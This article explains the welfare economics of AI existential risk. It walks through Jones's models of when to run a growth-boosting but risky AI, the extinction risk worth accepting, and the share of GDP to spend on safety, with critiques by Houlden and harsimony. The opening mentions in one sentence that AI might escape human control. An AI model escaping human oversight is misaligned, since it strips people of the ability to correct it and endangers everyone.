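# Spending on AI safety versus AI capability when AI might cause human extinction: the welfare economics

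## How economists set up the choice between AI progress and safety

The welfare economics of AI risk is a small branch of economics. It concerns how a society should divide its resources between making artificial intelligence more powerful and making it less likely to destroy humanity. AI that can do scientific research might speed up economic growth and cure diseases. It might also escape human control, or help someone build a weapon, and in the worst case kill everyone. More than 2,500 AI researchers answered a survey on the size of that danger, and their median estimate was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

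Economists usually begin with an imagined planner who maximises the expected welfare of society. The planner's choice defines the best allocation, which economists can then compare with what companies and governments do. Capability spending means resources that make AI more powerful, and safety spending means resources that lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, but most of the models treat it as extinction.

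The results mostly show what the planner should do under given assumptions about the size of the risk and how much people value extra consumption. These assumptions can be very rough. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calls the yearly risks in his first example "completely made up".

### Welfare when one outcome is extinction

Expected welfare is the sum of each possible outcome's welfare multiplied by its probability. In these models, death has a utility of zero, so extinction adds nothing to the sum. Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives, and let δ (delta) be the one-off risk, which is the probability of a catastrophe at a stated decision or over a stated period. Expected welfare is (1 − δ)V. Cutting δ by one percentage point is worth one percent of V, whether the risk falls from 50 percent to 49 percent or from 1 percent to zero.

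Assigning death a utility of zero is a convention, but it makes the level of utility matter. In most of economics, adding a constant to everyone's utility doesn't change any decision. Here the constant determines how much better it is to be alive than dead, which is what people would lose in a catastrophe.

Jones points out that this planner considers a tenth of the population dying and a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies equally bad, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of death either way. Many people find this odd. A planner who considered the chance of extinction worse would accept less risk.

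How much a richer future adds to V depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists commonly write a year's utility as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1,

where c is consumption per person, ū is the constant, and γ (gamma) is the curvature. The textbook name is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, because the same γ governs how strongly people dislike gambles over consumption. The value of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ). Doubling consumption halves that value when γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

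When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, ū. The term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is then negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū. When γ = 1, utility has no upper limit but grows slowly, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

Economists estimate ū from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Agencies use different figures. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. The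 Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for a base year of 2025.

Jones spreads $10 million over the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live. This makes a year of life worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 he uses for yearly consumption per person. Newer figures for 2023, DOT's $13.2 million and consumption of $56,000, give a similar multiple of 5.9. If today's consumption is set to 1, a multiple of six implies that ū is 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3. Yearly utility then rises with consumption as follows.

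| Curvature | Today's consumption | Twice as much | Ten times as much | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6 | 6.69 | 8.30 | no upper limit |
| γ = 2 | 6 | 6.50 | 6.90 | 7 |
| γ = 3 | 6 | 6.38 | 6.495 | 6.5 |

With γ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise yearly utility by a sixth. Extinction would remove all of it.

Models of AI apply the value of a statistical life (VSL) to risks of 1 or 10 percent, which is doubtful because the evidence behind it comes from much smaller risks. According to the EPA, its regulations typically lower a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and the VSL is estimated from choices such as whether to buy a smoke detector. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 10 percent risk would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people have. The VSL is still the best available guide to how people trade money against survival,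 but using it for risks this large is an extrapolation.

### Adding up welfare and risk over time

V covers many years, and the discount rate determines how much the later ones count. At 1 percent a year, welfare ten years from now counts about 90 percent as much as welfare today, and welfare a century from now about 37 percent as much. A constant flow of utility that lasts forever is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years of it at a discount rate of 1 percent, and 50 years at 2 percent. People may discount because they are impatient or because they may not live to enjoy what comes later. Whether a planner should also discount the welfare of people not yet born is a moral question, and the answer can change V greatly.

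Risk can build up over time too. The hazard rate, λ (lambda), is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rates over a period add up to H, the probability of surviving the whole period is e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years gives H = 0.4, so humanity has a 67 percent chance of surviving and the total risk is about 33 percent. Adding the yearly risks would give 40 percent, which is too high because a catastrophe can happen in year 30 only if none happened in the first 29.

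A constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain over an unlimited future. Permanent survival is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough for H, its total over all time, to stay finite, a condition central to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's analysis. For example, a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 20 years adds up to about 0.29, which leaves a 75 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

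A constant hazard also lowers V, just as a higher discount rate would. With a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a steady flow of utility is worth 100 years of that utility. Adding a hazard of 1 percent a year cuts this to 50 years.

### The next dollar: safety or capability?

These pieces fit into one general problem, a composite built for exposition. The closest published version is in Jones's paper on safety spending, where the course of AI progress is given and only the safety budget is chosen.

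A planner has income y. She puts k into capability and s into safety, and people consume what is left. She chooses k and s to maximise

u(y − k − s) + (1 − δ(k, s)) β V(k),

where β is the discount factor between the present and the future. Capability spending raises the value of the future, V, but it also raises the risk, δ. Safety spending lowers δ.

Now consider small changes. A "dollar" here stands for any convenient unit of spending; for a whole economy it might be billions. Write a for the amount by which one more safety dollar lowers δ, and b for the amount by which one more capability dollar raises it. Write V′ for what that capability dollar adds to V, and u′ for the utility people lose today by consuming a dollar less. Differentiating the planner's objective with respect to s and k, and setting each result to zero, gives two conditions:

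for safety, u′ = aβV;

for capability, u′ = β[(1 − δ)V′ − bV].

The benefit of a dollar spent on safety is the risk it removes times the discounted value of the future. The benefit of a dollar spent on capability is the improvement it makes to the future, which people enjoy only if they survive, minus the risk it adds times the value of the future. If the planner spends on both, the last dollar spent on each must yield a benefit equal to u′, the utility lost by not consuming that dollar. If even the first dollar spent on safety would yield less than u′, she spends nothing on safety, and the same rule applies to capability.

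Suppose that she has already decided not to consume a certain dollar and only needs to place it. It belongs in safety when aβV is larger than β[(1 − δ)V′ − bV]. Dividing both sides by βV and rearranging gives

a + b > (1 − δ) × V′/V.

The left side is the risk the dollar removes if spent on safety, plus the risk it would have added if spent on capability. The right side is the proportional gain in the value of the future from spending the dollar on capability, multiplied by the probability that humanity survives.

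If the risk is 5 percent and a capability dollar would raise V by 0.1 percent, the right side is 0.95 × 0.1 percent. The safety dollar is then the better choice when the risk it would remove plus the risk the capability dollar would add exceeds 0.095 percentage points. If the capability dollar would add 0.03 points of risk, the safety dollar has to remove more than 0.065. If the capability dollar would add more than 0.095 points by itself, it lowers expected welfare even when it costs nothing.

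Neither u′ nor β appears in this comparison. The value of a dollar of consumption today helps determine the planner's total spending, but it does not directly affect which use should get the next dollar. Curvature does, through V′/V. When a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a permanent 1 percent rise in consumption raises yearly utility by only a sixth of a percent. If consumption is otherwise constant, the 0.1 percent gain in the example therefore requires a permanent 0.6 percent rise in consumption. In a society ten times richer, with γ = 2, a year of life is worth 69 years' consumption. The same 0.6 percent rise then adds less than 0.01 percent to V, and safety becomes the better use of the money if it cuts extinction risk by about 0.008 percentage points, down from 0.095. With γ = 1, the threshold falls only to about 0.07. This difference explains much of the attention that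 economists give to γ. It also helps explain the "pivot to safety" by wealthier societies described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The formula treats safety and capability spending as separable, which they may not be. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research can also advance capability. A safety dollar with that side effect also brings a share of V′, though it may bring some of the added risk too. A capability dollar may lower total risk, making b negative, if more capable AI helps to solve safety problems or makes society rich enough to care more about them. Economists can estimate V′/V from growth assumptions and the VSL, but they have no comparable data for a or b.

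### What the different models fix and vary

*The A.I. Dilemma* has no safety budget. Jones lets the planner decide only whether, or for how long, to use an AI that speeds up growth at a given risk. In his later paper, society develops AI in any case, V no longer depends on what the planner does, and she chooses only s. When several catastrophes threaten at once, progress is again taken as given, but each danger has its own safety budget, and all the budgets draw on the same income y.

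Arguments about future generations concern β and whose welfare V includes. Jones's baseline for safety spending counts only the welfare of people already alive. Work on risk aversion changes γ or how the planner treats gambles, and work on disagreement replaces the single function δ with experts' conflicting estimates.

A model with two periods has too few to study the speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a hazard rate that rises with technology and falls when the planner gives up consumption for safety, and they vary the pace of growth. They separate state risk, which accumulates with time spent at a level of technology, from transition risk, which comes with each advance to a new level. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that halting technological progress is not safe if some risky technology already exists. In models of waiting, the planner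 does not initially know δ and chooses when to adopt the technology, since she may learn more before adopting it.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn replace the planner with rival firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, each for its own payoff. Pinter also studies the gap between private choices and social welfare, and shows in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare. In Gan's model, the budget is compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that an AI company owns or rents, and it is divided among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The services that customers give up take the place of forgone consumption.

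## When to use a dangerous AI at all

The simplest of these decision problems is whether to use a dangerous AI at all, and for how long. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) studies it with two models, which the November 2023 working paper sets out in full. Jones uses one to work out how long to run the AI and the other to work out how large a risk is worth taking to have it.

### How long to run it

Suppose the planner can switch the AI on, leave it running for T years and then switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, so it ends at c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today. Running the AI also carries a hazard rate λ (the paper writes δ), so humanity survives with probability e^(−λT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then consume c every year, and growth stops. Expected welfare is

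e^(−λT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ,

where N is the population and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. Both multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T. A planner who cares a great deal about the distant future would run this AI for exactly as long as one who hardly cares about it.

Now consider running the AI a little longer. Per extra year, the planner loses λu(c), the added chance of extinction times the utility at stake. She gains gc × u′(c), the added consumption times the value of one more unit of it. She should carry on while the gain is larger, and stop at the level of consumption c* where the two are equal:

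λu(c*) = gc*u′(c*).

Dividing both sides by λc*u′(c*) gives the stopping rule

v(c*) = g/λ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, the multiple that is about 6 in the US today.

In Jones's example, g is 10 percent and λ is 1 percent. If the planner runs the AI for one year, each later year of life has a 1 percent chance of being lost. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption. Consumption rises by 10 percent, which more than makes up for the loss, so she switches the AI on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and she switches the AI off once it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

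How much richer people must get before that happens depends on curvature. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, v(c) equals 6 + log c when γ is 1, 7c − 1 when γ is 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when γ is 3. Setting each to 10 gives the following results.

| Curvature | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
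| γ = 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption must grow about 55-fold (e⁴ ≈ 55). Jones notes that US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. The planner accepts a 1-in-3 chance of extinction for this growth, but her expected welfare is only 12 percent higher than if she had never switched the AI on, because the risk offsets most of the gain from growth. With γ = 2, expected welfare is 1.4 percent higher.

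If λ is 2 percent, the planner doesn't use the AI for even a day. The expected loss from the first year is 2 percent of six years' consumption, or 12 percent of a year's consumption, against a gain of 10 percent. The rule gives the same answer, because g/λ is 5 and a year of life is already worth six years' consumption. This holds for every γ, since γ affects only how fast that multiple rises, not its value today. The break-even hazard is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

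With log utility, then, a small change in the annual hazard changes the optimal period of use from 40 years to none. Jones stresses this sensitivity, and nobody can currently tell a hazard of 1 percent a year from one of 2 percent.

When γ = 1, the rule also has the odd consequence that lowering the annual hazard raises the total risk. The hazards over the period of use add up to 1 − 6λ/g, which rises as λ falls. If safety researchers halved the hazard to 0.5 percent a year, the planner would run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk would rise from 33 to 50 percent. As the hazard approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63 percent. She responds to every improvement in safety by running the AI longer to get more growth, because with log utility each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. This doesn't happen with γ = 2, where the total risk never exceeds about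 5.4 percent, whatever the hazard.

I​t would be a mistake to read the 33 percent as an estimate of what people would tolerate.

This conclusion follows from log utility, which economists often choose for convenience. It is at least as good a reason to doubt log utility for gambles this large as to take the gamble.

### Why poorer people would accept more risk

The multiple v(c) rises with consumption, so people at different income levels should disagree about the same AI. Someone poor gains a lot from extra consumption and gives up comparatively little for a small chance of death. Someone rich already has most of what money can buy, and mainly needs more years in which to enjoy it. The highest hazard at which a person would want the AI switched on is g/v(c). For g = 10 percent, this gives

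| Person's consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 1.9% a year | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| US average | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Twice the US average | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

With γ = 2, someone earning half the average income would accept five times as much hazard as someone earning twice the average, but with log utility the two would accept nearly the same hazard.

I wouldn't be safe to extend the table to the poorest countries, though that is where the argument seems to apply most.

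The same formula values a year of life at less than a year's consumption for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year (with γ = 2 and a US average of $40,000). Jones points out, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that this can't be right, since people would give up a year's consumption rather than die and lose it anyway. Below about $5,700 the formula makes life worse than death, and billions of people live on less than that. So the direction of the effect is plausible, but we can't use the model to estimate its size for most of the world's poor. The model also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate g, but poorer people have no reason to accept the risk if the gains go to someone else.

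In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggested that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person and so take gambles that others would refuse. A developer with risk aversion of γ = 1 could want to run the AI for 40 years, and a public with γ = 2 for only 4.5 years, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

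### How large a risk is worth taking

The stopping model squeezes the whole future into a single moment. In the richer model, consumption and population change over time, and the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never uses it. If she adopts it, humanity immediately faces a one-off risk δ of extinction. Adopting it is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is larger than U(without AI), where U is the value of the future if humanity survives. The two are equal at the risk cutoff

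δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

To calculate U, let r be the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births lower r because more people will be there to enjoy later years, and deaths raise it. If today's population and consumption both equal 1, and γ is above 1, then

U = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)].

The term ū/r is what the future would be worth if everyone were infinitely rich from the start. The term after the minus sign is how much less it is worth because they are not. Faster growth makes this shortfall smaller.

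Jones assumes a death rate of 1 percent a year (a life expectancy of 100 years) and a discount rate 1 percentage point above the birth rate, so r is 2 percent. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year. With γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10 percent growth, it is worth 350 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

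The working paper gives these cutoffs:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

"Infinite consumption" means an economic singularity, in which AI speeds up growth so much that consumption becomes infinite, here on the day of adoption. When γ is 2, even this is worth an extinction risk of only 7.1 percent. At today's consumption, people already have six sevenths of the highest utility they could ever reach, so at most one seventh is left to gain. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, in discounted terms. The singularity therefore adds only the other half, which is one fourteenth of the highest utility, or 7.1 percent.

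When γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit and the cutoff for a singularity is 100 percent, meaning the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and sees that reaction as consistent with many economists' use of γ above 1.

Most of the change in the cutoff happens between γ = 1 and γ = 2. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. With that value and 10 percent growth, the formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent. The survey that Jones cites has median estimates of 5 and 10 percent. A planner who accepted those estimates would use the AI if γ were 1.01, refuse it if γ were 3, and find the decision close if γ were 1.5 or 2.

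The value of a year of life also matters, though less. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff would be 8.7 percent if a year of life were worth three years' consumption instead of six, and 3.4 percent if it were worth nine.

### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that can speed up science might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers an AI that halves the death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, and so doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The cutoff then rises from 4.9 to 29.0 percent for γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent for γ = 3.

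Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives. If AI halved mortality but did not raise growth, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be about 26 percent. Extra consumption can only raise a year's utility from 6 towards its limit of 7, while an extra year of life adds the full 6 or 7, and the hundredth extra year adds as much as the first, apart from discounting. In the formula, lower mortality reduces r from 2 to 1.5 percent, so a constant flow of utility is worth 66.7 times its annual amount instead of 50 times. The planner could lose a quarter of that higher value in expectation and be no worse off.

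As Jones puts it, mortality and extinction are "in the same units". If the AI causes extinction at a hazard rate λ and each person dies of other causes at a rate m, then a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(λ+m)T). Only the sum λ + m matters to that person, because dying in an AI catastrophe is as bad for them as dying of cancer.

This is also the weakest point in the result. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths would need some further reason to accept a 25 percent risk of it in exchange for longer lives.

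Another problem is that Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts the extra people as a benefit. harsimony objects that an AI powerful enough to double lifespans would surely affect birth rates too, and tries several ways of valuing population. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk ranges from 52 percent, when each additional person counts fully, to 8 percent, when additional people add very little to welfare. An intermediate version, which takes the logarithm of population, gives 36 percent. I put little weight on that figure because the calculation sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

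 The people alive at the start therefore have no value in it.

However, the gain from longer lives doesn't depend on the extra people. Suppose someone cares only about their own life, discounts it at 1 percent a year and faces a 1 percent annual death rate. Halving that death rate raises the value of their life from 50 discounted years to 66.7, the same increase as before, so they would also accept a risk of up to 25 percent. The weight the planner gives to later generations can raise or lower the cutoff a lot.

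A cutoff also applies only to a single decision. harsimony points out that a society that keeps accepting large risks will eventually be ruined. If a planner accepted five AI systems in turn, each with benefits that justified a 29 percent risk of extinction, humanity would have an 18 percent chance of surviving.

### The later figures

Jones has since lowered some of these cutoffs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides summarising the published article, Jones (2025) reports a cutoff of 33 percent for log utility and 2 percent or less when γ is 2 or 3. With mortality halved, the cutoff for γ = 3 is 25 percent. The large change is at γ = 2, where the cutoff in the working paper was 4.9 percent.

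A change in the model may explain the difference between 2 and 4.9 percent. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which summarizes and extends the paper and borrows its title, describes a version in which people discount their own future at one rate and the planner discounts the welfare of later generations at another. The working paper uses a single rate for both. In either version, the cutoff is a few percent at most for γ = 2 or above, unless AI also lengthens lives. But the difference matters when comparing the cutoff with an expert's estimate of the risk.

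### What happens if the planner says no

The stopping model assumes that all growth ends when the AI is switched off. This overstates the benefit of using the AI, because economies also grow without it. Houlden adds growth of 2 percent a year after the AI stops and spreads the risk over the time the AI runs. With γ close to 1, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, the planner no longer uses the AI at all.

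In the cutoff model with γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 325, so running AI for one year at a hazard of 1 percent brings an expected loss of 3.25. That year raises consumption by 8 percent more than ordinary growth would have, which removes about 8 percent of the shortfall of 25, for a gain of 2. The planner therefore never starts the AI, although the original stopping rule had her run it for 4.5 years. The correction matters less when AI raises growth well above 10 percent, as Houlden also found.

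Both of Jones's models assume that refusing the AI is perfectly safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute. If AI would reduce a risk of extinction that exists without it, the cutoffs are too low.

### What happens if safety work can lower the risk

The planner in these models can only avoid the risk, not reduce it. The stopping model still bears on safety spending, because it gives some idea of what a safer AI would be worth. Expected welfare depends on the growth rate g and the hazard λ only through their ratio, so halving the hazard is worth exactly as much as doubling the growth rate. With γ = 2, either change would raise the planner's gain from having the AI nearly fourfold. The equivalence is exact only because the model ignores how long growth takes.

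The cutoff model also implies that an AI whose risk is below the cutoff can still be well worth making safer before using it. Suppose γ is 2 and the risk is 4 percent, just below the cutoff of 4.9 percent. Using the AI raises expected welfare by 3, from 325 to 328. A perfectly safe AI with the same growth would raise it by 16.7, so the risk eliminates more than four fifths of the potential gain. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply at that point.

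Houlden models such a delay. In his example, the AI raises growth to 30 percent a year at a hazard of 1 percent. A six-month pause lowers the hazard to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and the economy grows at 2 percent in the meantime. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4 percent in others. It is worthwhile only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the hazard to 0.9 percent.

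He then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. His original results favoured no pause in most cases. On 14 August 2025, Houlden reported in a correction that the code had found local optima instead of global ones, and that new code gives non-zero pauses in cases he names. A local optimum is better than nearby options but not necessarily the best overall, so a search that stops at one can settle on no pause because a short pause lowers welfare, and miss a much longer one that would raise it. He left the original table unchanged, so its zeros are not good evidence against pausing. The error doesn't affect the six-month calculation, where the length of the pause is fixed.

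These results also assume that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden doubts that a pause alone would do this, and argues that it should come with investment in safety research. A planner may also want to wait to learn how large the risk is. His model leaves this out because the planner in it knows the hazard from the start.

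## How much of national income to spend on reducing the risk

Houlden wanted any pause to come with investment in safety research. In a 2025 paper, Jones asks how large that investment should be. He writes that the question first seemed to him too open-ended for standard economics, but that the Covid-19 pandemic gave him a way to approach it.

Covid killed 1.3 million people in the United States, with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. People cut back their economic activity to avoid infection, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI carries at least as large a risk of death, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk might be reasonable.

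The comparison is loose, as Jones admits. The pandemic was fairly short, and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. An earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent, found that society would have paid up to 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid Covid. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, that Covid deaths and the cost of avoiding them were fairly well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy.

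The value of a statistical life gives a firmer starting point. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of income. But these figures are what people would pay to eliminate the whole risk for certain. How much they should spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

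### The rule for the best share

The model is the planner's general problem with AI progress taken as given. A person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. A catastrophe can happen once, at the end of the period, with probability δ(x), so one more dollar removes −δ′(x) of risk. The earlier condition for safety spending, u′ = aβV, becomes

u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV.

Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by c u′(c). The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income spent on safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s), and the condition reads

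s/(1 − s) = [−xδ′(x)/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(c u′(c))],

or, in words, effectiveness × risk × value of life. Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is what the person's future is worth in years of consumption.

Jones first tries this with round numbers. He takes the risk to be 1 percent and guesses an elasticity of 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk to 0.9999 percent. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

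Only the 180 comes from data. In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same 1.8 percent with ten times the elasticity and a tenth of the risk. Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal" in a January 2025 draft, but had changed this to "could be optimal" by March. Effectiveness also depends on how much people already spend, so the formula has s on both sides and doesn't give an answer by itself.

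The 180 is measured in years of consumption, so the 1.8 percent is a share of a single year's income. That is a one-time expense of about $1,000 per person.

### What the money buys

To get a full solution, Jones has to say how the risk responds to spending. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ (phi) is the fraction of it that spending can remove. The rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, remains however much people spend. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises.

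Since α is hard to think about, Jones replaces it with ξ (xi), the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. If people spend a share s of income on safety for T years, they spend sT years' worth of GDP, and (1 − ξ)^(sT) of the removable risk is left.

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the risk arrives after ten years. A full year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Curvature γ is 2, and welfare counts only people already alive. Jones reports these results:

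| Case | Best share of GDP, each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
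| Value of life $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest altruism | 29.5% | 0.56% |

"Modest altruism" means that people also care about a future population the same size as today's, and value each of those whole lives twice as much as the remaining life of an average American today.

Spending is lower than in the baseline both when it is ineffective and when it is very effective. There is little point in spending money that barely reduces the risk, and if spending is very effective, a smaller amount achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

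Curvature matters much less here than it did for the decision to use AI at all. With γ = 1 the baseline share would be about 18 percent, and with γ = 3 about 14 percent. The benefit of AI no longer depends on the choice, so γ affects only how much it hurts to give up consumption. This helps because the right γ is disputed. Lashkari points to studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income, which imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8.

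### Ten years of spending

The shares in the table are too high. In the baseline, people give up 15.8 percent of their income every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' income in total, and the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000 to each person, about 0.6 of a year's consumption. Jones also accounts for discounting and for a 40-year-old having only 30 years left when the risk arrives, which together reduce the benefit to about 0.4 of a year's consumption. People would be paying roughly four times what the extra safety is worth to them. The cost is larger than the benefit in all twelve cases.

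The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The paper sets consumption today equal to 1. In the risk function, that 1 is consumption over the whole period, since one year's GDP is 1/T. In the value of life, it is one year's consumption, since a life is worth 180. The model therefore counts ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption given up to fund it.

Counting the sacrifice in all ten years has the same effect on the best share as dividing the risk by ten in Jones's formula. With his other baseline values, the best share is then approximately as follows.

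| Risk with no safety spending | Best share of GDP, each year for ten years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 3% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |

If Jones's guesses about effectiveness are right, a selfish public facing his "relatively conservative" risk of 1 percent should spend nothing. An equally selfish public that believes the estimates of 5 or 10 percent from the survey of AI researchers should spend 8 to 16 percent of GDP. If the public has the modest altruism Jones assumes, even the 1 percent risk justifies spending nearly 5 percent.

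The survey therefore matters more here than in the original calculation, where 1 percent was already enough. Lashkari quotes two critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, complains that many of the questions are framed from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects to who funded the survey, worded its questions and analysed the results. If the survey overstates the danger by a factor of three or four, the best amount to spend could fall to zero.

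These calculations use the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones presented the same simulation results in August 2025. The abstract of the final book chapter, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered.

### When to spend nothing

People should spend nothing when even the first dollar costs more than it brings in, that is, when

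u′(y) > −δ′(0) βV.

From the risk function, −δ′(0) is αNφδ₀. Dividing by u′(y), and setting income to 1, turns the condition into

1 > αN × φδ₀βV/u′(y).

The second factor is the willingness to pay to remove all of the removable risk. In the baseline it is half of 1 percent of about 120 years' consumption, or 60 percent of a year's income. The first factor, αN, is approximately ξT. Jones therefore gets a simple rule: spend nothing if

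ξT × willingness to pay < 1.

His baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, with ξ at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The same would happen if only a tenth of the risk were removable instead of half. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3, also below 1.

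When the sacrifice counts in every year, T drops out of the rule, leaving ξ × willingness to pay. The baseline value is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so optimal spending is zero even without a fall in effectiveness. Spending a year's income would remove only half of a risk that people would pay 60 percent of a year's income to eliminate.

In both versions, the best share of income to spend changes sharply near the threshold. With Jones's own accounting, it is 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20 percent of the removable risk, and zero if it would eliminate 15 percent. It's hard to imagine a study precise enough to distinguish 20 percent from 15 percent.

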